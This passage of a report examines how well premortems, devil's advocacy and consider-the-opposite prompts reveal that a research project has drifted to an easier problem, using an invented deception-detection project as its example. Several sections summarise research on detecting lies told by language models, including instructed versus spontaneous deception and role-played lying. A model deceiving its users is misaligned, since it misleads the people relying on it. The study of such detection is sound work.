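# Premortems, devil's advocacy and self-red-teaming: how well they reveal that a research project has drifted from its problem

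## How a research project changes its question, and what a check must do to notice

Research groups use exercises such as premortems, devil's advocacy and red-teaming to look for faults in their own plans and conclusions. Most of these exercises target bad decisions in general, but people also recommend them for detecting drift. A project has drifted when the researchers have a sound answer to an easier question than the one they set out to answer, and haven't noticed the change. Groups in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, have adapted several of these exercises.

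In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has failed and each member writes down why. In response to a consider-the-opposite prompt, a person looks for reasons their conclusion could be wrong. A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a position, whatever they believe, while authentic dissent comes from someone who holds the opposing view. Dialectical inquiry is a debate between a plan and a counterplan based on opposite assumptions. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree run a joint study and settle the test in advance. In self-red-teaming, a researcher or group attacks its own work, alone or through critics it recruits. Alignment groups also write theories of change (chains of steps from a piece of research to the outcome it should bring about), failure stories (concrete accounts of how a method could go wrong) and lists of cruxes (beliefs that would each change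 the plan if revised).

### A year spent on the wrong lies

Suppose a team wants to learn whether a language model deceives its users. This is the target problem, the problem the project set out to solve. The team plans to train a classifier, a small statistical model, to tell honest answers from lies. The classifier's input is the language model's internal activations, the numbers the language model computes as it reads and writes.

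The team needs examples that someone has already labelled. Lies the model tells without being instructed to are hard to collect and harder to label, because the labeller has to decide whether the model meant to mislead or just got something wrong. So in the second month somebody suggests telling the model to lie. Nobody then has to judge the answers, because the prompt determines which ones are lies. By spring the team has thousands of examples, and the weekly meeting is about whether accuracy went up. After a year the team publishes a report on detecting deception, and its main result is the detector's accuracy on lies the team told the model to produce.

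The story is invented, but each step has a decent reason behind it. Research drift is the gradual movement away from the target problem. It can end in problem substitution, in which the team sincerely works on an easier problem without noticing the change. Problem substitution doesn't include a team that writes down that it will study instructed lies as a stand-in, and why, because that team has knowingly chosen a proxy task. Nor does it include a team that sees the gap and keeps quiet, which is a problem with honesty. Both teams already know about the gap, so neither needs an exercise to reveal it.

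Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, measured how much difference the exchange makes. The study ran something close to the team's experiment on one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and then took the step the team skipped by testing the classifiers on spontaneous lies, which the model told under an incentive but without an instruction. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so guessing earns 0.5. A classifier trained on instructed lies scored 1.000 on other instructed lies, but the best such classifier scored 0.893 on spontaneous lies. A classifier trained on spontaneous lies scored 0.934 on the same task.

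Working on the easier problem therefore mostly solves the yes-or-no question. The 0.893 probably overstates how well the team would do, because it came from training on activations at the end of the prompt and testing on activations from the response. A team with no spontaneous lies to test on would have had little reason to pick that combination. The transfer also failed when the classifier had to label each answer as a fabrication, an omission or honest. It made no mistakes on instructed lies, but it recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. These results come from a single model in scenarios that another model wrote, so the exact sizes may not carry over. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in a detector that scored high overall when both sorts of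 lie were pooled, but did little better than chance on most of the spontaneous ones. The paper does not take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle.

Instructed lies may also be the wrong kind of example, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They are concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to bring something about. A model that plays a liar on request may have no such aim, any more than an actor does. One prompt they examined casts the model as a secret service agent who must tell the President whether classified documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing its own rigid posture before giving its word that all was well. Asked what job the author of such prompts was likely to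 have, the model very often guessed AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues allow that detectors trained on role-play might work on strategic deception, but say that researchers lack the confidently labelled examples of it needed to find out. The imaginary team moved towards the easier problem because it lacked those examples.

Psychologists have described a similar exchange on a smaller scale. *Slower is not always better* summarises Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick's idea of attribute substitution, in which a person who needs to judge one quantity judges an easier, correlated one by default. The substitution may not feel like an error to the person making it. Mata (2023), in *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, studied short puzzles that invite an obvious but wrong answer. People were about as confident in their wrong answers to the puzzles as in their right answers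 to general-knowledge questions. They were even more confident when they solved a puzzle correctly, so their confidence did partly distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The comparison with research is limited, because a project lasts far longer than a puzzle and involves colleagues and data that could expose a mistake or entrench it. Still, it gives a reason not to treat a team's confidence as a sign that the team is working on the right problem.

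### The error of the third kind

Kimball (1957), in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, called this sort of mistake an error of the third kind, which he defined as "giving the right answer to the wrong problem." In statistics, an error of the first kind is a false alarm, and an error of the second kind is a miss.

In one of Kimball's cases, an engineer brought a statistician a list of 19 particle sizes and asked how to estimate the average and spread, given that his method could not register anything below the smallest size. The busy statistician handed him a paper on samples with a missing tail, which satisfied them both. But the engineer had chosen those sizes himself by deciding when to take his readings, and what he had measured was the percentage of particles larger than each one. The mistake came out only because a number he calculated fell far outside the range of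 a table in the paper. In another case, a researcher took advice by telephone on comparing two correlations, and the statistician learned that the advice did not fit the data when the two men happened to meet at a seminar. No procedure caught either error. Kimball blamed poor communication and recommended persistent questioning of the experimenter, which is sensible when one person knows the real problem and the other doesn't, but in a team that has drifted, there may be nobody who still has the original question in mind.

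*On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind* (Mitroff and Featheringham, 1974) defines this error as a probability, the chance that someone has worked out an answer to the wrong problem instead of the right one. The paper compares how the value of a problem state changes across representations of the problem. Mitroff later described the same error as "solving the wrong problem precisely", a chapter title in his book *Smart thinking for crazy times* (1998).

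Mitroff and Bonoma (1978), in *Psychological Assumptions, Experimentation, and Real World Problems*, applied the error to research, describing it as the probability of running the "wrong" experiment. They point out that the usual safeguards of experimental design apply only after someone has defined the problem. The lie-detection team can reduce its false alarms and misses on instructed lies by doubling its dataset and repeating every run, without learning whether instructed lies were the right thing to study.

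The error of the third kind is broader than problem substitution, since it also includes projects that had the wrong problem from the start. Substitution should be easier to catch, because the team once had the right problem and may have written it down.

### Four steps from an objection to a changed project

A check corrects a drifted project only if someone thinks of the objection, says it, and gets the group to accept it, and the project then changes. This report uses these four steps to compare the practices, but no study derived them.

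The lie-detection project could fail at any of them. Perhaps nobody wonders whether a lie told on request is the same as an ordinary lie. Perhaps a new engineer does wonder, but says nothing because it is month ten and the people who built the dataset are in the room. If she speaks up, the lead may reply that a lie is a lie and that the classifier is nearly perfect. Or everyone may agree with her, but the team only adds a sentence to the limitations section and continues as before.

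Moderate losses at each step add up quickly. Here are some invented probabilities, chosen only to show the arithmetic. Say there is a 0.7 chance that someone thinks of the objection. Given that, there is a 0.8 chance that the person says it. The group then accepts it with probability 0.6, and after accepting it changes the project with probability 0.7. None of these figures looks alarming. The chance that the project gets back to its target problem is their product:

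0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

If a new exercise guaranteed that someone thought of the objection, the product would rise to about 0.34, and about two out of three drifted projects would carry on as before. An experiment that only counted objections would still show complete success. If the exercise also made objections feel like a ritual, and acceptance fell from 0.6 to 0.4, the product would be about 0.22, slightly worse than with no exercise.

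Repetition helps in principle. Four independent attempts, each with a 0.24 chance of success, would give roughly a two-in-three chance that at least one succeeds. But the attempts are probably not fully independent when the same people bring the same blind spots to every meeting. The calculation also leaves out false alarms. Some objections of this kind are mistaken, and a team that changed course for every one might never finish its project.

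### What the experiments measure

Studies of these practices seldom follow an objection through all four steps. They tend to use a handful of measures:

| Measure | Step it reaches | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reasons for failure | Thinking of the objection | Whether any reason concerns the choice of problem, and whether anyone would say it to colleagues |
| Confidence in a plan or answer | None clearly; a fall may mean that a person has accepted some objection | Which objection, and whether anything changes |
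| Assumptions found | Thinking of it, and saying it where the group talks aloud | Whether the group accepts the point and acts |
| Consensus, satisfaction and commitment | Acceptance of whatever the group settled on | Whether the group settled on the right problem |
| Decision quality | All four, for a problem the experimenter has fixed | Whether the group would notice a change of problem |

Decision quality is the best of these for most purposes, but the experimenter usually gives the group a case and a question that doesn't change. Baer, Dirks and Nickerson (2008), in *A Theory of Strategic Problem Formulation*, made a related complaint that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry mainly test a set of solutions and their underlying assumptions, and take the problem as given. Yet *Dialectical Decision Theory*, an early paper in *Management Science*, had proposed the dialectical method specifically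 to minimise errors of the third kind, which means solving the wrong problem.

The published paper, *Microfoundations of Strategic Problem Formulation* (Baer, Dirks and Nickerson, 2012), explains why later outcomes are a poor measure of how well a team has defined its problem. The quality of a decision also depends on how well people search for solutions and carry them out. Judging a formulation by whether managers accept it encourages people to keep controversial ones to themselves. Baer, Dirks and Nickerson prefer to count the relevant alternative formulations a team produces. That is an improvement, but it still covers only what a team thinks and says, and a team could list ten versions of its question and then go straight back to working on instructed lies.

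A direct test would measure whether a practice made researchers notice that their problem had changed. A search found no such test, but it consisted of only two web queries and did not cover preprint or medical databases, so one may well exist. Still, Baer and colleagues wrote in 2012 that empirical research on structured processes for formulating problems was "now needed", which suggests that there was little of it then too.

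The closest experiment is Niederman and DeSanctis (1995), *The impact of a structured-argument approach on group problem formulation*, in which 29 student teams defined a problem either through formal argument or by writing down ideas privately before sharing them. Formal argument took longer and did not lead teams to search more for information. But the teams that used it achieved a better combination of coverage of the critical issues and agreement about them, and were more satisfied with their definition and more committed to acting on the results. These gains help a project that starts with the right problem, but in one that has drifted, extra commitment could make the definition harder to change. The experiment did not include drift, so it could not test this.

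In other experiments, people produced ideas or restated a problem. Volkema (1983), in *Problem Formulation in Planning and Design*, found that a technique for broadening a problem statement may help people generate ideas, especially outside their own expertise. Urging them to take problem formulation seriously had little measurable effect. In *The right tool for the right task*, 118 people restated an ambiguous problem in as many ways as they could, and structured thinking techniques were less effective on it. This result is mildly discouraging because research questions are often ambiguous in this way.

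Field records have a different gap. Baer and colleagues cite a 1981 study by Marjorie Lyles of 33 case histories from large American companies, in which 75% of the problems that went through problem-solving had to be reformulated. Companies evidently do discover that they have been working on the wrong problem. The other 25% is harder to interpret, because it would include both companies that had the right problem from the start and companies that never noticed their mistake.

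Researchers could test directly whether these methods reveal drift by giving teams a written aim and a half-finished project whose main measure has already moved away from it. They would assign some teams a premortem or a devil's advocate, then record who spots the mismatch, who mentions it, whether the others agree, and what the team does next.

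## Premortems: explaining a failure before it happens

Gary Klein, a cognitive psychologist, devised the premortem for teams that are about to start a project. He worried mainly that people who saw a weakness in the plan would keep it to themselves. A premortem could therefore help a project that has drifted if one member has private doubts, but it is less clear what it can do if nobody has any.

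### From briefing to revised plan

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) sets out the procedure for managers. The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. The team has to explain this failure as if it had happened, whereas in an ordinary critique the leader would ask what might go wrong. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of, especially those that would normally seem impolitic to mention. Starting with the project manager, each person then reads out one reason that nobody has given yet, and the leader keeps going round the room until the lists run out. Afterwards the project manager goes through the combined list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

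In one of Klein's sessions, staff at a very large company explained the imagined failure of a billion-dollar environmental project. One executive suggested that interest had waned after the chief executive retired. Another blamed a government agency for revising its policies, which had weakened the business case. Few people would offer the first explanation in a normal meeting, particularly with the chief executive present.

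Other versions differ mostly in how they present the imagined failure and how long people write. McDermott (2023), of the American research organisation MITRE, recommends telling the team about a crystal ball that shows the failure but not its cause. People get two minutes to write reasons, and two more at the end to write what they could do to prevent a fiasco. A 2017 guide from an association of US Department of Energy contractors, EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, has a gloomier script with lawsuits, dismissals and former colleagues who avoid each other's eyes in the street. Its silent writing can last 20 minutes, and the facilitator moves on when fewer than a fifth of the team are writing at the same time. The extra time could help reveal drift, because people presumably write the familiar risks first and may not get much further in two minutes.

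Participants write down their reasons before sharing them because talk narrows what people think about. According to EFCOG, in conventional brainstorming the most vocal members dominate and the others follow them, or somebody goes off on a tangent or starts solving the first problem raised. *Premortem*, by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, cites a meta-analysis in which groups brainstorming together produced fewer unique ideas than people working separately. Silent writing also makes junior members commit to a reason before they learn what the project manager thinks. They then read out one reason at a time, because a first speaker who read out a whole list might leave the next person with nothing to add.

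A premortem doesn't force anyone to read out an awkward item. The new engineer on the lie-detection team could write "these are the wrong lies" but read out her line about computing costs instead. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow* describes a "brainwriting" premortem, used by some health researchers, which combines imagining the failure with exchanging ideas in writing. That might help her, at least if her colleagues can't tell who wrote what.

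### Objections that people already had

In both of Klein's project examples, the premortem brought out something that a long meeting had not. In one, a team was preparing to give advanced algorithms to military planners of air campaigns. During the premortem, a member who had said nothing in the lengthy kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm wouldn't easily fit on some of the laptops used in the field. The software would take hours to run when users needed quick answers, and he thought the project was impractical unless someone found a workaround. The developers had already built a powerful shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team adopted the shortcut, and Klein reports that the project was highly successful.

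The other example was a research project. A senior executive suggested that it had "failed" because the team had too little time to prepare a business case before a corporate review of new products. Nobody had mentioned time constraints in the 90-minute kickoff meeting. The project manager changed the plan to fit the review. Klein doesn't say how long the executive had known the date, but presumably someone at the company had already scheduled the review.

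These are the inventor's own success stories, with no comparison group. Still, McDermott saw the same silence at a class that Klein taught in 2022. Klein gave the participants time to read the agenda and asked for questions or comments, but nobody spoke. When he asked who had silently questioned the agenda, hands quickly went up. McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events and assumed Klein must have a reason for them. A newcomer to the lie-detection project could easily assume the same about the dataset. The class is weaker evidence for the premortem itself, because Klein brought out the doubts just by asking about them directly, without having anyone imagine a failure.

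McKinsey Quarterly suggests that people stay silent partly because a project tends to be most harmonious at the start, when raising a problem can look disloyal. They also hold back to protect political or personal interests, even when the leader asks for honest criticism. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing for the Atlantic Council, an American foreign-policy institute, found that word of a government premortem could also reach the press or Congress, and that participants could use the exercise to weaken or delay a strategy. They ran theirs quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record.

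That kind of secrecy probably makes people more candid, but it has a drawback for a project at risk of drifting. If the engineer brings up the dataset in March and nobody writes it down, the team will have no record to check in October.

Miller also led an outside review team for the US defence department between 2002 and 2007. He reports that in a couple of dozen reviews of military concepts, the team and the sponsors always learned something new from a premortem. That is encouraging, though learning something new is a low standard for outsiders reviewing a plan.

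### What the 30% figure measured

Klein's article cites one study, published in 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. They studied prospective hindsight, in which people explain a future event as if it had already happened. According to Collins in *The premortem*, they compared imagining that an event had certainly occurred with considering that it might occur. People who imagined that the event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it. Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons.

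Klein described the result differently, writing that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%." Collins points out this discrepancy, which is large. If a person would normally list ten reasons, two of them right, a 30% increase gives thirteen. If the three extra reasons are all wrong, the person has identified no more of the true causes than before, and the share of right answers has fallen from 20% to 15%. The extra reasons could also include a right one, but counting the reasons doesn't show whether they do.

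Klein's version has spread. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) repeats it almost unchanged, and EFCOG's version is about the ability to identify risks. The tobacco study makes a stronger claim, that prospective hindsight improves the accuracy of identifying future outcomes by 30%, which would make it a forecasting method. Miller and Rosenblum stay closer to the finding as Collins describes it, and say only that people more easily think of plausible reasons for an event when they imagine it has already happened.

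An event that may happen and one that certainly has happened differ in both tense and certainty. The 30% figure, as Collins gives it, doesn't separate the effects of the two. Knowing which of them matters would be useful, because a leader could say "this will certainly fail" and keep the certainty without pretending to look back.

There is some indirect evidence on each. *Prototypical prospection* argues that people imagine future events in a more stereotyped way than past ones, so a past tense might bring out more particular reasons. But the paper attributes the difference partly to real history, which constrains how people imagine the past, and the past in a premortem never happened. Terpini and D'Argembeau found in *Uncertainty Salience Reduces the Accessibility of Episodic Future Thoughts* that drawing attention to uncertainty makes future events harder to bring to mind, which fits the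 idea that a definite failure is easier to explain. Neither paper is about plans, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

### Lower confidence, then a rebound

Klein helped run an early test of the full method, and its abstract is in the *Book of Abstracts* of ISCRAM, a conference on information systems for crisis management. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 people, whom Collins describes as university students, to evaluate a university's plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic. One group critiqued the plan, one listed pros and cons, one listed only cons, one did a premortem, and one served as a baseline. Everyone rated their confidence in the plan several times during the test.

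Both kinds of list and the premortem lowered confidence reliably more than the baseline. The abstract doesn't include open critique among the methods that beat the baseline. The premortem lowered confidence the most, and Collins puts its effect at about twice that of the lists. Veinott and colleagues attributed this to assuming that failure is certain and focusing on the reasons for it.

Nobody carried out the flu plan, so the experiment can't show which group's confidence was most accurate. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident to begin with. Collins also reports that when the participants went on to propose solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. For an ordinary plan, this is what a manager would want, since the team has found faults and dealt with them. But a team that has drifted could find and fix faults unrelated to the drift, then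 regain its confidence while still working on the wrong problem.

Keysor and colleagues later tested whether imagining any definite outcome would lower confidence in a plan. They gave 53 students a plan for responding to a security breach, in which the university would tell everyone to change their email password within five days. Some students imagined that the plan had failed completely, some imagined that it had succeeded completely (a "promortem"), and some did a filler task. Confidence fell more in the premortem group than in the other two (p = .024, d = .81, a large effect), and only the premortem group differed from the filler group. Both imagined outcomes were equally certain, so certainty alone doesn't explain the fall in confidence, and it seems to matter that the outcome is a failure.

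In a second experiment, 43 students did a premortem either alone or in a group, and the two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on confidence. Keysor and colleagues took this as a sign that working in a group did no harm, but an experiment with so few people could easily have missed a moderate difference. The result still suggests that a premortem could affect the confidence of a researcher working alone, although a solitary premortem can't bring out what a colleague has kept quiet.

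### Whether the reasons are any good

*How to Catch a Black Swan* (Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, 2016), which shares its title with Gallop's dissertation, came closer to testing Klein's claim about correct reasons. The experiment involved 101 experienced programme managers and engineers in teams of four to six. The researchers trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem, then gave it 45 minutes to find risks in a plan and recommend changes. The plan was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact, so that it could explode near its target.

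Collins describes an unusual scoring method. A panel of senior faculty members rated each risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique had produced it, and a risk counted as "quality" only if it scored above 70 on both. The scenario came from a real project whose planners had missed some serious risks, so the panel could check which teams found them. Premortem teams identified more quality risks, proposed better changes to the plan, and were better at finding the risks that the real planners had missed. According to the dissertation's abstract, the premortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests.

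This is probably the best evidence for the premortem, because it compares the reasons with something outside the team. But it still concerns faults in carrying out a fixed task. Every team knew the job was to fit a new fuse, and none had to work out whether the navy needed something else.

Another experiment measured what people did after a premortem. In *Premortem light* (2016), 48 army cadets at Michigan Technological University tackled six unfamiliar field challenges in small teams. Each team used a shortened premortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the rest. With the premortem, the teams made fewer errors and fixated less on one approach while solving the problem, and the course took no longer overall. Fixation has something in common with drift, since the lie-detection team is also stuck on one way of getting labelled examples. But the cadets' challenge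 stayed the same throughout, and they found out almost at once whether their plan had worked, while a research team may wait years for that feedback or never get it.

Researchers at the same university also compared the premortem with a worst-case-scenario exercise. When 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons for failure and solutions. But when another 82 people assessed a complex and unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons. Groups also came up with more solutions than individuals. In both experiments, the two methods produced different kinds of reasons.

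For detecting drift, the kinds of reasons a team gives matter more than the number. A team could list forty reasons, all about staffing and equipment, and miss the one about its choice of problem. The result shows that changing the exercise can change the kind of fault people look for, which is a reason to word the prompt carefully, but it doesn't show that a premortem leads a team to question its choice of problem.

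Teams can now hand the exercise to a language model. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can predict which questions their own forecasts will depend on. They had models forecast the same event many times and recorded the factual questions on which the forecasts disagreed. For 59 college basketball games, the models had read every scouting report that the forecasts would use, but the questions they predicted still matched the actual disagreements less often than a random shuffle would have. In one game, a predicted question was whether free throws would be decisive, but the forecasts differed on how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier game.

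Reber and colleagues included a premortem among the prompts for a separate set of 15 public forecasting questions, but they pooled it with ten other prompts, so its own performance is unknown. A point on which forecasts disagree is also not the same as a cause of failure. Even so, the fluency of a model's list of risks is poor evidence that the list includes the ones that matter.

### The risks in the register at Savannah River

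The largest field record of premortems comes from the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where contractors deal with liquid radioactive waste. They tried the premortem soon after Klein's article appeared, found 46 risks in about two hours, and made it a standard part of new projects. EFCOG later reviewed 39 of their premortems, which had identified 1,232 risks in total. A session took about three hours and produced between 11 and 60 risks, with an average of 32.

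After a premortem, project teams normally reviewed their work activity by activity, from design through construction to testing, and added any further risks they found. The combined list became the project's risk register. Of the 425 risks in the registers, 313 (74%) came from premortems and the rest from the later reviews. EFCOG concludes that the premortem finds the vast majority of a project's risks.

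That percentage makes the premortem look slightly better than it was, because the premortem always came first and so got the credit for any risk that the review would also have found. EFCOG also calls the premortem far more efficient than other techniques but gives no timings for the others. It bases its inference that the two exercises are about equally good at finding serious risks on two charts that show the same four percentages (6, 13, 41 and 40). The match may be a coincidence, or the same chart may have been included twice by mistake.

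The bigger limitation is that a register contains only the risks that somebody found. Suppose the projects also had U risks that nobody thought of. The premortem's real share would be

313 / (425 + U)

This figure is 74% with no missing risks, 60% with 100 and 37% with 425. The registers are the same in all three cases, so a manager cannot tell which case is true by counting their entries.

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by catching some, tagging them, putting them back, and seeing how many of the next catch have tags. A project could estimate its total number of risks in the same way, using two teams that search without seeing each other's lists. If one team finds 30 risks, the other finds 20, and 15 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 15 = 40. The teams have found 35 different risks between them, so about five are probably missing. The Savannah River figures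 can't be used this way because the reviewers were adding to the premortem's list, so there was no independent overlap to count.

Two separate lists wouldn't solve the problem for a drifted project either. The fish calculation assumes that the two searches are independent and that every fish has a fair chance of being caught. If both teams assume that instructed lies are the right thing to study, neither will list that assumption as a risk. Their lists may overlap so much that the estimate of missing risks is close to zero.

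The target problem is also easy to keep track of at Savannah River, because people are likely to notice if a waste tank is still full. EFCOG recommends including a "wild card", a person from outside the project with broad experience who tends to challenge the status quo. This might help with drift, but EFCOG's figures don't show how much those people contributed.

### Blaming things outside one's control

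A premortem can lead people to give more reasons for an outcome and still direct attention away from the people doing the work. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) tested this with 2,345 participants in three preregistered studies and a pilot. In the main studies, 937 people predicted basketball playoffs, 708 predicted fantasy football results and 615 set themselves a health goal. In the pilot, 85 people tried to solve anagrams. Depending on their group, participants imagined a bad outcome (a premortem), a good one (a "preparade") or an outcome without being told which kind, or did no exercise. Those who did an exercise listed at least two reasons for the outcome. Everyone could then try to improve their result, for example by doing research or revising a prediction.

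The premortem lowered confidence, most clearly compared with the preparade. But people who imagined failing were more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and less likely to blame their own skill or effort. They were no more likely than the others to act to improve their results. A search found only one later version, an entry by Gandhi and colleagues (2022) in the *Academy of Management Proceedings* under the same title.

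This is worrying for drift because the choice of problem is well within a researcher's control. The lie-detection team, for example, chose its dataset. If its members react as these participants did, they will blame an imagined failure on a shortage of computing power or a rival group that published first, and they will mention the dataset less often than they should. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* tells teams to discard any scenario over which they have no control. This popular remedy might not help much, because it removes outside causes such as the weather but doesn't add causes within the team's control that nobody wrote down.

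There are reasons to expect a research team to do better. The participants worked alone, but a team may include colleagues who didn't build the dataset and so have less reason to protect it. Luck also decides many basketball games. Klein's procedure makes the project manager responsible for revising the plan, whereas these participants could leave their predictions unchanged. And the cadets performed better after their premortems, so premortems do sometimes lead to action. But Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer's study had far more participants than the other experiments, and its result applies most directly to a researcher doing a premortem alone.

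### Two prompts for the lie-detection team

Klein designed the premortem for the start of a project, and EFCOG also recommends holding it early, because people feel less guilty about naming risks before anyone has done the work. But drift happens later. The lie-detection team switched to instructed lies in its second month, so a premortem at the kickoff could only have predicted the switch. By month ten anyone can see the switch, but pointing it out means criticising colleagues who spent most of a year on the dataset.

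Koller and Lovallo say that teams traditionally run a premortem after deciding to go ahead, to reduce the project's risks and not to reopen the decision. They think this improves people's incentives, and they may well be right, since nobody has to fear that an honest answer will kill the project. But the same limit could lead people to think they shouldn't raise doubts about the target problem.

Suppose the team holds a premortem in month ten anyway. The leader asks everyone to imagine that a year has passed and the project has failed, and to spend ten minutes writing down why. One member writes that a new version of the language model changed the activations and broke the classifier. Others write that the prompts were too similar, that the computing budget ran out, that another laboratory published first, and that reviewers wanted results on more models. The leader varies the prompts, sets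 aside some computing time, brings the submission date forward and adds two models. These changes are sensible, but they only give the team a better detector of instructed lies.

Someone could have answered the prompt by writing that the detector had missed the lies that models tell of their own accord. But the team has talked about success as accuracy on its own dataset for most of a year, so its members naturally take "failed" to mean poor accuracy or an unpublished paper.

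Suppose the leader reads aloud the first sentence of the original proposal, which says that the team wants to learn whether a language model deceives its users. The leader asks the team to imagine that two years have passed. The paper was praised, and other groups have repeated the experiments and got the same accuracy, but still nobody can tell whether a model is deceiving its users. The team then has to explain why.

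Most of the first list no longer applies, because the computing budget can't have run out and the reviewers were happy. Someone might write that the team had asked for every lie in the dataset, or that a model playing a liar has no aim of its own to mislead anyone. Someone else might write that the classifier raised so many false alarms that no company used it, which is a real worry but has nothing to do with drift. The first two answers suggest collecting a few dozen spontaneous lies and running the classifier on them, which would take little work. Going by Luikham's results, the team would probably find that the classifier could often tell lies from honest answers but was poor at recognising the kind of lie.

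The second wording is an inference that none of the experiments above tested. The form of the exercise affected which categories of reasons people gave, so a prompt that rules out the usual explanations should leave more room for others. Klein now teaches a variation for goal-driven planning called the "Success Scan", which ShadowBox Training's *The Power of Pre-mortems* lists without describing the steps. In AI alignment, Paul Christiano's failure stories start from a similarly specific way for a method to go wrong.

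It could also fail. Participants may just give different outside causes, such as "the field didn't follow up" or "models changed too quickly". The praise might reassure people, since in the password experiment imagining success did not lower confidence. If the leader describes the target problem from memory, the description may already have drifted towards instructed lies, which would remove the contrast the exercise depends on.

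This kind of premortem can also produce false alarms. Once the leader has declared that the target problem is untouched, people will find reasons for that whether or not it's likely to be true, and they could persuade themselves to abandon a good proxy task. An ordinary premortem can produce imaginary risks too, but those usually lead only to an extra precaution, while this one could lead the team to drop the project. It is therefore better to check the answers, as with the few dozen spontaneous lies, before changing course.

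Researchers could also compare the two wordings on half-finished projects that have drifted, by assigning the prompts at random and including some teams whose measure still fits the written aim. A useful prompt would lead more of the drifted teams to question their choice of problem without having the same effect on the teams that had not drifted.

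## Considering the opposite of one's own conclusion

A consider-the-opposite prompt is simpler than a premortem because one researcher can look for reasons against a conclusion in a few minutes, without imagining a future failure or calling a meeting. Psychologists have tested versions of it since the 1970s, and there is fairly good evidence that it makes people less one-sided. To detect drift, though, the researcher also has to pick the right conclusion to reverse.

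### Telling people where to look

People who favour a hypothesis tend to test it by looking for support. Greenwald et al. (1986) describe several forms of this habit, such as remembering mainly the facts that fit, and conclude that a person's first hypothesis has a clear advantage over later ones. *Known Unknowns* (2015) gives the Iraq war as a possible example. The Bush administration promoted the hypothesis that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction, and observers may then have sought out evidence for it and given that evidence too much weight.

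If people search this way, trying harder won't help much, because they will find more support for their conclusion. Wanting to be fair may not help either, since a one-sided search can feel fair to the person doing it. They need an instruction to look for evidence against their conclusion.

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared that instruction with an appeal to fairness. In their first experiment, people who supported or opposed the death penalty read about research on whether it deters murder. Such people tend to accept research that agrees with them and find fault with research that doesn't. The researchers told one group to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror. They told another group to keep asking themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had supported the other side.

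In the second experiment, participants tested an impression of someone's personality, for example by choosing questions to find out whether the person was an extravert. People often choose questions that would make almost anyone seem extraverted. Some participants were again asked to be fair. Others were told to consider the opposite or were given materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. In both experiments, prompting people to consider the opposite reduced the bias more than asking them to be fair did.

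Participants' desire to please the experimenters is unlikely to explain the difference, because an appeal to fairness makes it at least as obvious what the experimenters want, yet the appeal worked less well. If the lead of the lie-detection team asked everyone to be honest with themselves about the result, she would therefore be using the weaker instruction.

### One reason against an answer

Four years earlier, *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) had tested a similar idea on general-knowledge questions with two answers each. One question asked whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. People chose an answer and gave the probability that it was right. People are usually overconfident on such questions. In earlier studies, they were right only about 75% of the time when they said they were 90% sure.

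In the first experiment, 73 volunteers answered one set of questions normally. For another set, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer. Their confidence matched their accuracy much better on the second set, although they were still overconfident when they felt 90% sure or more.

The second experiment, with 200 people, tested which kind of reason made the difference. After choosing an answer, each person wrote one reason supporting it, one reason contradicting it, or one of each. Only those who wrote a contradicting reason alone became significantly better at judging how likely they were to be right. Writing a supporting reason had no effect, presumably because people were already thinking of a supporting reason without being asked.

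Surprisingly, writing one supporting and one contradicting reason helped only slightly, and the improvement was not statistically significant. Koriat and colleagues noticed that the contradicting reasons in this group often only qualified the supporting ones. A review form with boxes for both strengths and weaknesses collects the same pair, so it might work less well than a form with a box for weaknesses only.

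People also found it hard to argue against themselves. Koriat and colleagues dropped 11 of the 66 people in the contradicting group because they had written only or mostly supporting reasons, though the improvement was still significant with them included. Even when people wrote down an objection, they may not have given it much weight. In the first experiment, people's confidence rose with the strength of their reasons for the chosen answer (a correlation of .66) but was almost unrelated to the strength of their reasons against it (−.02). A research team might similarly think of an objection, and even voice it, without quite accepting it.

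The prompt mostly changed how confident people were and only slightly changed the share of right answers. A team that used it might end up with more realistic confidence in its answer to the easier question.

### Alternatives other than the opposite

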